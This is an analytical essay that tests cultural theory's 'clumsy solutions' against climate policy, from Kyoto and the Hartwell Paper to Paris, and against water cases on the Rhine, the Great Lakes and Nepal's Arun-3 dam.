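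Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* puts the combined reduction by countries with targets at between 7% and 12.5% in the first period, more than the promised 5.2%. But most of the fall came before the treaty existed. Emissions were already 11.2% below the 1990 level by 1994, largely because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed. Countries there received more permits than they could use and could sell the surplus, known as "hot air". Meanwhile, global emissions rose by 44% between 1997 and 2012, mostly because of growth in developing countries.

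To measure the treaty's effect on these totals, researchers have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it, and two researchers who used similar methods disagree. Nada Maamoun concludes that industrialized countries would have emitted more without Kyoto. Ralph Winkler finds no significant benefit, and thinks the treaty may even have hindered reductions in some countries. The British think tank Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) attributes Britain's and Australia's success mostly to luck, and notes that Canada and New Zealand greatly increased their emissions without penalty.

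"Merely irrelevant" is therefore a harsh but defensible summary of Kyoto's effect on emissions. There is much less support for "positively harmful", which would require evidence that governments would otherwise have done something better. The United States stayed out of the treaty and was free to try something better, but during Bush's presidency it did not start a large program to make clean energy cheaper.

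### What they proposed instead

In 2001, Verweij instead proposed a less formal kind of cooperation, less dominated by states and aimed at cheap clean energy. Prins and Rayner expanded this into seven principles: many policies at once ("silver buckshot" instead of a silver bullet), no insistence on universal agreements, trading schemes that grow from the bottom up, decisions at the lowest practical level, more research into energy technology, more money for adaptation, and policies that help the climate without aiming at it directly.

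After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 ended without a binding agreement, Prins and Rayner took up the indirect approach with twelve others. *The Hartwell Paper* (Prins, Galiana and colleagues, 2010) argues that emissions will fall only as a by-product of things that people already want, and it names three: affordable energy for everyone, including the 1.5 billion people who then lacked electricity; cleaner air and protected forests; and societies that can cope with dangerous weather. Soot from indoor fires, for example, was killing about 1.8 million people a year, and soot from all sources contributed between 5% and 10% of the human influence on warming. A government can cut soot to protect people's lungs, and this will slow climate change whether or not people believe in it.

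For carbon dioxide, they start from the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (emissions ÷ energy)

Few politicians will campaign to reduce the population or make people poorer, so emissions cuts have to come from using energy more efficiently and releasing less carbon per unit of energy. The Hartwell Paper projected that energy use would triple by 2050. Halving emissions would then require the carbon released per unit of energy to fall to 0.5 ÷ 3, or one sixth of its old level, a cut of 83% (the paper gives 87%). If energy use only doubled, the cut would still have to be 75%. The paper concluded that clean energy must become cheaper than fossil fuels without subsidies, and proposed a low tax on carbon, with the revenue reserved for developing clean energy.

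Prins and colleagues call these proposals clumsy, but "portfolio" would fit better, because they insist that governments pursue each of the three goals separately, by its own logic, and not combine them into one package. The paper also omits simpler living, the egalitarians' remedy for profligacy. Prins and colleagues share the egalitarians' concern for the poor, but they treat economic growth as a political necessity and reject a "framing around human sinfulness". Even if these ideas succeeded, that would not be much evidence that policies need every way of life.

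### The seven predictions

Verweij's seven predictions cover the main perspectives in the debate, the fate of the Kyoto Protocol, international emissions trading, competitive renewable energy, the domestic government action needed to achieve it, a nonbinding global treaty, and the need to explore adaptation, carbon capture and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

Thompson and Rayner set out the rival perspectives in 1998, and much of the debate in 2026 still fits them. Campaigners who want the economy to shrink, officials who draw up carbon budgets and investors who trust in new technology are easy to place. Other positions are harder to place. In 2025 the US government dismissed concern about the climate, much as the individualists had, but it also went against free-market principles by ordering coal plants that were about to close to keep running. The overall pattern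 also has a simpler explanation, which is that the three stories resemble the left, center and right of politics in rich countries. An observer could have described those without using grid and group.

The expectation that Kyoto would do little about emissions was widespread, dates from 2001 at the latest, and was mostly correct. Cooper (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, blamed the treaty's missing countries and its lack of monitoring and enforcement. Aldy, Barrett and Stavins (2003), in *Thirteen Plus One*, compared it with thirteen alternatives. The usual economic explanation is free riding. Each country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own, so a treaty without penalties will change little. This explanation does not depend on how many framings the treaty left out.

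Emissions trading has a more mixed record. Verweij (2003), in *Curbing Global Warming the Easy Way*, cited critics who saw the Kyoto schemes as an institutional nightmare, and Prins and Rayner argued that no government had ever created a global market by decree. Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism fell from about €20 in 2008 to less than €1 at the end of 2012, and the world still has no single carbon market. But Cooper had already explained in 2001 that trading would require politically unacceptable payments between governments. Purdon, in *Lament for the Kyoto Protocol*, describes other critics who expected the market to wither away.

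The EU's emissions trading system did much better than *The Hartwell Paper* expected. The paper reported three price crashes and concluded that the system had failed to promote clean technology. The EU later restricted the supply of permits, and the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much in 2024 as in 2005, though cheaper renewables also contributed. Trading across borders is evidently feasible among some thirty countries with strong common institutions, even if a world market is not.

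Cheap renewable energy was the theorists' best prediction. By 2001, Verweij was arguing that governments should concentrate on making clean energy cheap, while many official forecasters expected solar power to remain marginal for decades. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90%, and in much of the world such electricity is now cheaper than electricity from new coal or gas plants. But the price of solar panels had fallen by roughly a fifth with every doubling of total production since the 1970s, so anyone who extended that trend could have made the same forecast without the theory.

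The Hartwell Paper was less accurate about renewables. It predicted that subsidized renewables would run into hard political and economic limits, and that large-scale storage would have to wait for major breakthroughs. Much of the fall in the cost of solar panels and batteries came from mass-producing existing kinds. German subsidies created an early market for the panels, and Chinese factories later supplied most of the world. The paper did recommend that governments become early customers for new technology, which is closer to what happened, but it emphasized research more.

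Verweij's 2003 article argued that domestic government action was needed, and the Hartwell Paper, by Prins and colleagues, made the case in more detail. It reported that American energy firms invested only 0.23% in research, compared with 20% for drug companies. Governments in Germany, China and elsewhere later did a great deal to create the solar industry, which supports the argument. However, standard economics also predicts that firms will neglect research that competitors can copy, and the Hartwell Paper itself relied on this reasoning. Its indirect approach has a better claim to originality. Prins and colleagues observed that China was building renewables for energy security, cleaner air and industrial leadership, and those motives proved powerful. Their proposal for a dedicated carbon tax fared less well. They welcomed a new Indian levy on coal meant to pay for clean energy, but in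 2017 India began using the money to compensate its states for a tax reform.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the nonbinding treaty in Verweij's list, at least where targets are concerned. Countries must submit pledges, but they choose the content and face no penalty for missing them. Verweij had asked for a less formal approach in 2001, although the universal scope of Paris conflicts with Prins and Rayner's advice. A more ordinary explanation for the treaty's form is that binding targets were politically difficult. In *How to Curb Global Warming after ‘Hopenhagen’ and ‘Climate-Gate’*, Verweij (2010) recalls a senior diplomat from a large developing country saying in November 2001 that governments would never agree on a successor to Kyoto's first period. The diplomat could see how far apart they were without relying on a theory. Governments did agree on a second period in 2012, but it entered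 into force only on the day it expired. By 2015 the American negotiators also wanted to avoid a vote in the Senate, which would almost certainly have rejected binding targets.

It is harder to say whether Paris has been effective. Nearly every country joined, but the United States left, came back and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme's projection of warming by 2100 under existing policies has dropped from more than 3°C at the time of the agreement to about 2.8°C in 2025. Cheaper clean energy probably explains much of the drop. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still at record levels in 2025. Kyoto also deserves some credit for what Paris has achieved, since Climate Foresight notes that many of the Paris mechanisms, including its carbon markets and adaptation fund, came from the earlier treaty.

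The call to explore adaptation, carbon capture and geoengineering is more a recommendation than a prediction. In 2007 Prins and Rayner asked for more spending on adaptation, and in 2009 Rayner helped draft principles for geoengineering research. Climate scientists now assume that countries will have to adapt, and that meeting the Paris goals will require removing some carbon dioxide from the air. But poor countries received only about $26 billion of international public money for adaptation in 2023, less than a tenth of what they are estimated to need each year by 2035, and carbon capture plants can trap little more than 0.1% of the world's emissions. Anyone who expected emissions to fall slowly would have recommended the same, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and warming continues until emissions stop.

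A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that its rivals made the outcome less likely. To use invented figures, if Kyoto had a 90% chance of failing under cultural theory and an 85% chance under ordinary economics, its failure would favor cultural theory by a ratio of about 1.06. Seven independent successes of this kind would raise the ratio to only 1.5. The seven predictions are far from independent, however. Kyoto's fate, the trouble with trading and the form of the Paris Agreement all reflect the difficulty of binding sovereign governments, while cheap renewables and the government action that produced them are close to being one prediction. Three independent successes would give a ratio of only 1.2. The theorists therefore need successes that their rivals did not expect. One of the Hartwell authors was already claiming a "track record of successful analysis" in the British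 magazine Standpoint in 2010, when few of these outcomes apart from Kyoto's troubles were known.

### When a framing rests on false facts

Thompson and Verweij wrote in 2004 that none of the three stories was "wrong", in the sense of being implausible or incredible. But the individualist story contained statements about clouds, volcanoes and climate models that scientists could test, and most of these have proved inaccurate.

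The individualists argued that natural sources of greenhouse gases were much larger than human ones, so nobody could yet tell whether people were responsible for any warming. Natural flows of carbon dioxide are larger, but before industrialization the oceans and plants absorbed about as much as nature released. Volcanoes emit less than 1% as much carbon dioxide as people do, and the carbon that has built up in the air has the chemical signature of fossil fuels. The individualists also expected additional clouds to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but later research indicates that changes in clouds will, on balance, add to the warming. They distrusted climate models, but 14 of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 were consistent with the warming that followed, after researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel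 on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, described the human influence on warming as "unequivocal".

These errors affected the proposed remedy. Thompson and Verweij quote extensively from Roger Bate of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. Bate wanted governments to do nothing except remove subsidies and other market distortions until scientists understood the climate better. Someone who accepts that people are warming the planet and that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries has much less reason to wait.

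Cultural theorists did not make these errors. Verweij called global warming "the gravest of ecological risks" in 2003, and Prins and Rayner accepted the IPCC's view that the problem was real. In their note about water flowing uphill, Thompson and Verweij add that what people can reasonably dispute can change. On this reading, the individualists' doubts were reasonable in 2004 but no longer are. But the IPCC had already concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. The theory does not explain who decides when a claim is no longer reasonable, or what should happen to a framing that depends on that claim.

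The obvious fix is to check the factual claims separately and use the competing framings to debate values and remedies. Cultural theorists more or less did this when they kept the individualists' interest in cheap technology but not their doubts about warming. However, Thompson and Verweij list "the clear separation of facts and values" among the flawed principles of policy analysis. They are right that the separation is never perfect, since a person's values influence which facts seem worth checking. But without some version of it, a policymaker who responds to every voice cannot distinguish a neglected insight from a mistake.

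Checking claims one at a time also protects unpopular critics. The economists Ian Castles and David Henderson attacked the IPCC's scenarios, pointing out that even the one with the least warming had South Africa, Algeria and North Korea overtaking the United States in income per person within a century. According to Thompson and Verweij, scientists involved with the IPCC replied that the economists had misunderstood the models and were politically motivated, but did not deny the basic criticism. The IPCC later found that the disputed method made little difference to projected emissions. The economists had found a real weakness with a fairly small effect, which could be established only by examining their argument.

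### The four claims in the climate case

The three stories are weak evidence that there are only a few framings. Thompson and Verweij already had the typology and chose organizations to illustrate it, so they did not test it much. They also note that Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had become more hierarchical over time, which the theory permits but does not predict.

The claim that each framing captures only part of the problem has better support. Many supporters of Kyoto paid too little attention to adaptation and to the falling cost of clean energy. The individualists noticed the falling cost, despite their errors about the atmosphere, but so did others. Verweij's 2003 article repeatedly cites Hermann Scheer, a German Social Democrat who campaigned for solar power as an escape from large energy companies, and some of Greenpeace's solar forecasts were closer to the truth than official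 ones. Useful information came from outside the official framing, and from more than one way of life.

The publisher's description of the 2006 book gives the strongest version of the claim about omission, that failure "inevitably results" whenever a collective decision excludes a perspective. Kyoto is a poor test of this claim because it is not obvious which perspective the treaty excluded. It had binding targets for hierarchists, tradable permits for individualists, and an exemption for poor countries that egalitarians could defend as justice. An analyst who did not know how the treaty turned out might well have called it clumsy. Thompson and Verweij can answer that officials designed all three parts from above, and that a market created by decree is not really individualist. But then they need a rule for deciding whether a policy includes a way of life or merely imitates it.

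The Hartwell Paper contains an awkward counterexample. Prins and colleagues report that France and Sweden had decarbonized more than any other country, through publicly led nuclear and hydroelectric power. The French government launched its main nuclear program in 1974 without a parliamentary vote, to make the country less dependent on imported oil, and continued it despite large protests. The program was very hierarchical, and it has kept French electricity low in carbon for decades. The ozone treaty, which Policy Exchange considers a model of success, is another possible exception. If the French case stands, leaving out a framing may still make failure more likely, but not inevitable.

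Solar power is the best candidate for a clumsy success. Opponents of nuclear power supplied early enthusiasm, governments guaranteed prices, and competing manufacturers drove down costs. Nobody planned this combination, but it resembles the individualist route to clumsiness, in which rivals push against one another without consensus. It is not clearly a greater success than French nuclear power. France obtained about three quarters of its electricity from reactors within roughly fifteen years, faster than any large country has done with solar, but the reactors became more expensive to build over time, and few countries copied the program. Solar panels became cheap enough for almost every country to buy. Before using this comparison as evidence that combining framings works better, an analyst would have to decide whether success means a rapid cut in one country's emissions or a technology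 that spreads around the world.

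## Water policy: the Rhine, the Great Lakes and dams in Nepal

Cultural theorists' other main case studies concern water. On the Rhine, chemical companies cut their pollution by more than the law required, and the river became much cleaner. In Nepal, activists helped stop an expensive dam, and smaller power stations took its place. Both were successes, although Nepal's did not last. But nobody set out to combine rival framings on the Rhine, and in both cases ordinary economics and politics explain much of what happened.

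### Cleaner discharges under looser law

*Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes* (Verweij, 2000) compared what factories released into the Rhine and the Great Lakes between 1970 and 1998. The Rhine valley had nearly 50 million inhabitants and about 18% of the world's chemical industry. About 33 million people lived around the lakes, and almost half of the 500 largest industrial companies in the United States had their headquarters in the surrounding states. Verweij used the political scientist Arend Lijphart's method of choosing cases that differ in the suspected cause but are otherwise as similar as possible. Both regions were rich and democratic, with similar industries and about the same level of concern for the environment, but they had different political institutions.

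The study covers only industrial wastewater, because geography and public spending also affect other kinds of pollution. Verweij left out Canadian factories, many of which belonged to American companies, because the two countries were too closely linked to count as separate cases. The evidence includes 59 interviews with officials, companies and campaigners on the Rhine and 48 on the Great Lakes.

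American rules were stricter. The Clean Water Act of 1972 and its amendments called for waters fit for fishing and swimming by 1983 and no discharge of pollutants by 1985. American companies had to install the best available technology, while German companies needed only "generally accepted technology" until 1990. The United States and Canada also cooperated smoothly through the International Joint Commission, whose budget was about eight times that of the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine. The Rhine governments got on so badly that the Netherlands recalled its ambassador from Paris in 1979.

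Despite all this, Verweij found that discharges into the Rhine were cleaner than those into the lakes. Companies on the Rhine did not have to publish their discharges, so he estimated them from chemical concentrations in the river, which water companies had monitored since 1970. For the lakes he used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American companies have had to report their releases since 1988.

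| Measure | Great Lakes | Rhine |
|---|---|---|
| Six highly toxic, long-lasting pollutants in the 1990s | Companies still released small amounts of all six | Three were undetectable; PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals), mercury and lead were still present |
| Cuts in industrial water pollution from 1988 | About 60% | 80% to 90% for many chemicals |
| Cuts from the early 1970s to 1986–87 | No data | 80% to 90% for many chemicals |

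Verweij attributes the remaining PCBs in the Rhine to old sediment and notes that mercury and lead also occur naturally. If both sets of cuts on the Rhine are right, the river's pollution by many chemicals had fallen by 96% to 99% by 1998. But the two 80% to 90% figures and the 60% figure do not cover exactly the same substances. The American figure also covers all open water in the Great Lakes states, not only the lakes.

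### Why the companies invested

Verweij's explanation is that companies on the Rhine invested much more than the law required. The German chemical giants Bayer and Hoechst took large financial risks to develop new ways of treating wastewater, and the industry's association arranged for big companies to teach small ones. Companies on the Great Lakes mostly did what the law required and tried to weaken it. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that about 90% of its water regulations had ended up in court. A company could put off investing until its case was over, which sometimes took years.

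He traces this difference to several institutions. American law lets companies and campaigners sue regulators, which gives each side a reason to exaggerate. Congress can set impossible deadlines because the executive branch has to meet them. American companies depended more on shareholders who wanted quick profits, while companies on the Rhine relied more on banks that could wait. National values don't fully explain the result, since the Swiss distrust central government about as much as Americans do but still agreed about water.

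Verweij also considered whether pollution fees could explain the difference, since most Rhine countries charged them and the United States did not. He rejected this because the fees were so small. In 1995 companies in the German states along the Rhine paid about 86 million marks in fees, while the chemical companies on the river alone spent 1.32 billion marks on protecting water. But a company that cleans up its wastewater to avoid a fee will pay very little of it. A fee gives companies a financial reason to cut pollution when the charge for one more unit exceeds the cost of removing that unit, and Verweij doesn't report that cost. Germany raised its fee from 12 to 70 marks a unit, so fees may have had more influence than he allows.

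The article uses historical institutionalism, which explains politics by how a country's institutions have developed. No part of its explanation depends on grid, group or the four ways of life. *Transboundary environmental problems and cultural theory* (Verweij, 2000), published the same year, applies cultural theory to the same two regions. If the same facts fit both approaches, they give little reason to prefer cultural theory.

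How the two regions treated environmental groups is harder to reconcile with the case for clumsiness. On the Great Lakes, these groups had a legal right to comment on new rules, sat on the International Joint Commission's advisory boards and sent observers to the official negotiations of 1987. The Rhine commission began communicating with such groups only in 1996, when the river was already much cleaner. Anyone who looked only at how well officials listened to egalitarians would have expected the lakes to do better.

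A defender of the theory could reply that many groups spoke in the Great Lakes debate but few responded to each other. Hostile crowds shouted down company representatives at the commission's meetings in 1991 and 1993. In 1992 the commission recommended eliminating chlorine from the region, and companies set up two organizations to fight the proposal. That fits the "shouting match" that Thompson and Verweij warn against. But the American system of lawsuits and congressional hearings is also about as close as real politics gets to their individualist route to clumsiness, and Verweij believes it made companies less willing to invest. His study therefore supports cooperation between companies and officials more clearly than it supports including every way of life.

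### Durfee's critique

Durfee (2002), in *When the Natural World Presents Facts to Political Theorists*, thought Verweij's question was good but his answer was poor. Her main objection is that lakes and rivers differ physically. Water passes down the Rhine in a few weeks but stays in Lake Superior for about 170 years. A lake can hold pollution from factories that closed long ago, and the Great Lakes are so large that many chemicals fall into them from the air, some from outside the region. In her view, a comparison of "most similar" cases cannot ignore such differences.

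Verweij (2002), in *Rejoinder*, replied that he had compared what factories released, not water quality. He is right for the period after 1988. The American register lists releases into water separately from releases into air, so neither old sediment nor airborne pollution affects the 60% figure. Durfee was mistaken to suggest that Verweij had confused factory releases with water quality.

Durfee is right about the earlier period. Verweij had no American figures from before 1988. He argued that companies on the lakes could hardly have made bigger cuts than those on the Rhine, because such cuts would have almost eliminated chemical pollution, and fish and birds still contained contaminants. But fish in Lake Superior could have carried chemicals from the 1960s even if every factory had stopped releasing them in 1975. The rejoinder does not answer this objection. The remaining evidence for those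 years is indirect, mainly another researcher's finding that German chemical companies invested twice as much in environmental protection as American ones from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s.

The comparison of the six toxic pollutants has a related weakness, because it sets what American companies reported releasing against what laboratories could detect in the Rhine. Verweij argues that the monitoring was too thorough to miss any release, but the river carries roughly 2,200 cubic meters of water a second where it enters the Netherlands. At a detection limit of 0.001 micrograms per liter, which applied to some pesticides in Verweij's data, nearly 70 kilograms of a chemical could flow past undetected each year. Companies on the Rhine may also have been releasing small amounts of all six.

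Durfee also objected to the omission of Canada, whose politics are more consensual, but she did not address Verweij's good reasons for leaving it out. Still, comparing Ontario with the American states across the water would have kept the lakes the same. Close ties between the two countries would tend to hide any difference between them, so finding one would have been strong evidence.

Durfee and Verweij also disagreed about the International Joint Commission. Durfee wrote that Verweij blamed it for making things worse. Verweij called this a misrepresentation and cited a passage in which he had described the commission's work as probably beneficial in such an adversarial setting. But on the next page of the original article he called its actions "harmful to the environmental protection of the Great Lakes", so Durfee had read him correctly. It is less clear whether the commission did harm.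 Durfee pointed out that recent inputs of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which come from oil and burning, were about the same in the lakes and the Rhine, but ten times higher at New Orleans, on the Mississippi, which is outside the commission's control. This suggests that for this group of chemicals the Rhine was no cleaner than the lakes. It doesn't show that the commission helped, because the lower Mississippi has a great many refineries and chemical plants.

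Verweij is more convincing than Durfee on two smaller points. Durfee thought he had relied too heavily on an interview with the Council of Great Lakes Industries, but he had not believed the council when it told him that its members took many voluntary measures. She also suggested that proportional representation made European politics more cooperative by giving Green parties seats, but the German Greens first entered the national parliament in 1983, too late to explain the cuts of the 1970s.

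Durfee proposed several better tests. Researchers could compare the Rhine with the rivers that connect the Great Lakes, such as the Detroit River, or compare Dutch lakes on the Rhine with lakes of similar size that feed the Great Lakes. They could also measure chemicals in fish, since most people come into contact with the chemicals that way, although species accumulate them at different rates.

### An error in the standards

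Verweij corrected an error at the end of the rejoinder. His main evidence that companies had gone beyond the law was that 18 of 22 pollutants in the Rhine were already below the 1991 limits by the mid-1980s. An expert at the Rhine commission had since found mistakes in six of the measurements, and the correct figure was 14. Verweij maintained that the conclusion still held, and cited a 1996 study by Thomas Bernauer and Peter Moser that had also found companies doing more than they had to.

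The article's limits for metals are probably wrong too. Eight of the 22 pollutants are metals, and their stated limits are between 4,000 and 20,000 times higher than the measured levels. The limit for mercury is 250 times what the United States allows in drinking water. The Rhine commission set its targets for metals in milligrams per kilogram of suspended sediment, and Verweij seems to have read them as milligrams per liter of water. Without the metals, 10 of the 14 remaining substances in the original table were below their limits. One of these is hexachlorobenzene, for which the laboratory could establish only that the level was less than ten times the limit.

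The same limits appear in Verweij's comparison of American and European standards. He reports that the Great Lakes had the stricter standard for seven of eleven pollutants. Three of those seven are metals, and without them each region has the stricter standard for four pollutants. American law was still tougher in its goals and in the technology it required, so the puzzle remains. But the evidence that companies exceeded their obligations is weaker than it looked, and it is impossible to tell from pollutant levels in the Rhine how much of the improvement came from companies and how much from new city sewage plants.

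### The Rhine as a clumsy solution

In *The remarkable restoration of the Rhine*, Verweij (2017) returned to the Rhine alone, this time explaining its recovery with cultural theory. The article starts from two puzzles: companies reduced their toxic discharges by more than the law required, and governments quarreled over measures that they were all taking at home. A 1976 treaty on salt had almost no effect. Under another treaty that year, on chemicals, the governments put only three substances on their priority list in ten years, although the European Commission suspected about 1,500 of being toxic. Yet the levels of many toxic substances fell by 60% to 80% between 1970 and 1987, a somewhat smaller drop than Verweij had reported in 2000.

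The actions behind this drop are easy to describe in the theory's terms. Governments issued permits and taxed pollution, as hierarchists would. Companies invented cheaper ways to clean their wastewater, as individualists would expect. Campaigners with egalitarian views organized protests, sued the French salt mines and held an unofficial "water tribunal" in 1983. Nobody designed this combination, which took about 17 years to produce those results.

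It was partly a portfolio, since each group used its own preferred remedy and didn't need the others' permission. But the groups also responded to one another. *From Sandoz to Salmon* (Villamayor-Tomas, Fleischman and colleagues, 2014) describes how downstream water companies and environmental groups used the published measurements to give the Rhine a reputation as Europe's sick river, which pushed the chemical industry to act. BASF, a notorious polluter, invested in new treatment plants and publicized them. This is good evidence that campaigners can change what companies do from outside the official process, but weaker evidence that the companies adopted the campaigners' view of the problem, since a company that cared only about its reputation would have done the same.

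Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues explain most of the story differently, using the theory of common-pool resources, which is about how people who share something like a fishery or a river avoid ruining it. The theory predicts success where there are few users, the boundaries are clear and everyone can see who is doing the damage. The Rhine had a handful of governments, some very large companies and an excellent monitoring network. The theory also helps explain the quarrels between governments, since most of the polluting factories were in France and Germany, while the Dutch suffered most of the harm.

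Between 1985 and 1996, nitrogen pollution in the Rhine from factories, sewage plants and other identifiable sources fell by 50%, but nitrogen from farms and other scattered sources fell by only 8%. The river, the countries and the political culture were the same in both cases. Farmers are numerous, however, and nitrogen is hard to trace to a particular field, so common-pool theory predicts the smaller decline. To explain it, cultural theorists would have to show that the politics of farming left out a way of life that the politics of industry included.

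### The Sandoz spill

On 1 November 1986, a warehouse belonging to the Swiss chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel. Firefighters' water washed about 30 tons of pesticides into the Rhine. *The evolution of Rhine river governance* (Schiff, 2017) reports that the pesticides killed almost all the fish and plants for some 400 kilometers, and that people as far away as the Netherlands had to stop taking drinking water from the river for several days. Inspectors had approved the building's safety measures four days before the fire. Other chemical leaks followed within weeks, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident that April had already made the public nervous.

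Governments then moved much faster than before. Ministers met within weeks, and in 1987 they adopted the Rhine Action Program, which aimed to halve the pollution and bring back the salmon (ICPR, *The Rhine for everyone!*, 2017). In *Integrated water management for the Rhine river basin* (1997), Wieriks and Schulte-Wülwer-Leidig, two senior officials of the commission, call the disaster a turning point in its approach. Verweij's 2000 article mentions the disaster mainly in a footnote.

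The spill cannot explain the cuts of the 1970s and early 1980s. Cadmium, for example, had already fallen a long way before 1986. But Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues found that progress became less clear in the early 1980s and picked up again in the second half of the decade. Verweij has figures for both the Rhine and the Great Lakes only for years starting in 1988, just over a year after the spill on the Rhine. The difference between 60% and 80–90% could therefore reflect the spill as much as the style of politics.

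There are two reasons not to credit the Rhine cleanup entirely to the Sandoz disaster. Bernauer and Moser, whom Verweij cites, concluded that the Rhine Action Program did not contribute much to the cleanup, although fear of another scandal may have moved companies to act without it. Schiff argues that countries can cooperate over a river without a crisis, and that governments could respond so quickly only because they had been working together for decades. Their commission dated from 1950. The disaster could still have mattered, since a disaster may speed up cooperation that is already possible.

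The Rhine's history also looks less consensual than in Verweij's comparison with the Great Lakes. Sanders and van de Grift, in *‘The Rhine as One River’*, trace disputes over the pollution back to the 1950s and show that many groups took part, including water companies, growers and environmental activists. Verweij found that lawsuits had little effect on the cleanup, but Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues consider both the continuing threat of Dutch compensation claims and Dutch money for upstream polluters crucial to the success of the Rhine Action Program. If they are right, the Rhine benefited from some of the same kind of legal conflict that Verweij blames for the trouble on the Great Lakes.

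The salmon came back more slowly. Schiff reports that more than 5,000 adults returned from the sea after 1990, but much of this progress came only after governments built passages around several hydroelectric dams, from 2000 onwards. Getting fish past dams was a different problem from cleaning wastewater, and it took the same coalition longer to solve.

### Stopping Arun-3

The Nepalese case began in 1985, when a Japanese study identified a site on the Arun, a remote river in the northeast of the country. The World Bank and other donors planned a power station called Arun-3 there in two stages of 201 megawatts each. In 1989 the Bank estimated that the first stage would cost $490 million. The estimate later rose to about $1.1 billion, or almost $5,500 for every kilowatt of capacity, partly because an Indian embargo had raised the price of building materials. Nepal could not have built the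 station without foreign loans and engineers.

After a popular movement ended the absolute rule of Nepal's king in 1990, people could criticize such plans more freely. Saklani (2021), in *Anti-dam struggles and the technopolitics of hydropower*, sorts the arguments against the Arun-3 dam into four groups: distrust of the donors, a wish for national control over Nepal's rivers, anger at corruption, and doubts about whether the project made sense while relations with India were poor. The project would cost more than one and a half times Nepal's annual budget, and the loan conditions stopped the country from starting any other hydropower project until Arun-3 was well under way. Critics also feared the effect of about 10,000 workers and their families on communities in the valley.

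The opponents are hard to place in one way of life. Many were engineers, economists and lawyers from Kathmandu, and one of their best arguments was that the electricity would be too expensive. Dixit, one of the campaigners, writes in *Toads prevail upon the harrow* (2010) that they compared the cost with that of similar projects, obtained an independent review from an American laboratory, went to Nepal's Supreme Court for access to documents, and lobbied US senators. They also complained to the Inspection Panel, which the World Bank had just created to investigate whether the Bank was following its own rules.

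The campaigners also offered an alternative, with smaller stations of up to 100 megawatts that Nepali companies could help build, a government that regulated more and built less, and village groups that distributed the electricity. This is one of the few times in the water cases that anyone deliberately combined remedies from different ways of life. But the combination came from only one side of the dispute, and Arun-3's planners did not accept it. Saklani's interviewees remember the planners insisting that there was no alternative.

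In August 1995 the World Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew the Bank's support for the dam. The official reason was that the project was too risky and Nepal needed a different strategy. The Inspection Panel had pointed to the strain on the country's finances and its limited ability to carry out such a large project, and a German state bank had pulled out. The activists had been campaigning for about six years and almost certainly contributed to the decision, especially as the Bank was already under attack over the Narmada dams in India. But it is hard to say whether they would have won if the dam had been cheap.

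The campaigners noticed facts that the official plan had neglected, which supports the claim that each framing covers only part of a problem. But the most important of these facts was the price, which a competent accountant could have found. The accountant might have had no reason to look, though, because the World Bank's staff had already spent years preparing the loan.

### The smaller power stations

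Dixit reports that the hydropower projects completed between 1996 and 2002 provided a third more electricity than Arun-3 would have, in almost half the time and at two thirds of the cost. Each unit of electricity was therefore about half as expensive (⅔ ÷ 4/3 = ½). That saving is large, but smaller than the opponents claimed. Saklani repeats their claim that private companies in Nepal were already building similar projects for less than a fifth of the price per kilowatt. The government also announced a fixed rate at which private companies could sell power to the grid. New rules let village groups buy electricity in bulk, and about 110,000 households gained access to power this way.

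The largest of these projects, Kali Gandaki A, has a capacity of 144 megawatts, and the government built it with loans from Japan and the Asian Development Bank. Nepali companies and banks accounted for 77 megawatts. So the years after Arun-3 were less of a break with big, foreign-funded construction than they appear from the numbers, although Nepal no longer depended on a single project.

Cultural theorists treat this episode as evidence for clumsiness. In *Hype and Hydro (and, at Last, Some Hope) in the Himalaya*, a chapter in the book on clumsy solutions, Gyawali (2006) attacks the officials who had long promised Nepal a fortune from high dams and electricity exports to India. Thompson later made a broader argument from eight case studies of aid in Nepal. As IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Thompson worked, describes it, aid often fails because markets and hierarchies drive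 it, and it has succeeded mainly when activists have forced their way in. The failures in this body of work include Arun-3 and a 1980s plan by a Finnish logging company and Finland's aid agency to privatize a forest.

On this reading, the World Bank and the government spoke for hierarchy, the foreign contractors spoke for the market, and the activists added the missing egalitarian voice. This reasonably explains how the dam's supporters lost. But the World Bank withdrew rather than change the project in response to its critics, and the various builders who followed could work separately. That looks more like a portfolio than a clumsy solution, except for the rules on village electricity, which required the state utility to deal with groups it had previously ignored.

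Dixit, who tells this story along with Gyawali, took part in the campaign, and Gyawali called such dams "vanity projects" in 1992. Their figures may well be correct, but a supporter of Arun-3 would probably have chosen a different end date. By 2010, according to Dixit's own account, Nepal had power cuts of 10 to 15 hours a day in the dry season. Dixit attributes them to a change in politics after 2001, when the country was in a civil war and officials went back to their old approach. The share of people with electricity had also risen from about 10% in 1990 to about 40%, which increased demand. Arun-3's 201 megawatts would presumably have helped if the dam had ever opened, but opponents point to Melamchi, a foreign-funded project to bring water to Kathmandu, which began in 1998 and suffered years of delays, accidents and allegations of corruption.

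The successful period lasted about six years, after an equally long campaign. If the arrangement had satisfied every way of life, it should have been more stable. A civil war could have upset almost any policy, so the short duration isn't decisive, but it makes Nepal poor evidence that clumsy solutions last.

### The dam's return

Arun-3 came back more than a decade after the World Bank left. The new version has a capacity of 900 megawatts, more than twice the original plan's. SJVN, a company owned by the Indian state, is building it and will run it for 25 years before handing it to Nepal. The first Arun-3 was meant mainly to supply Nepal, but the second will send most of its electricity to India, the kind of scheme Gyawali had mocked. By 2021, when Saklani wrote about it, construction was well advanced and there was no large protest movement.

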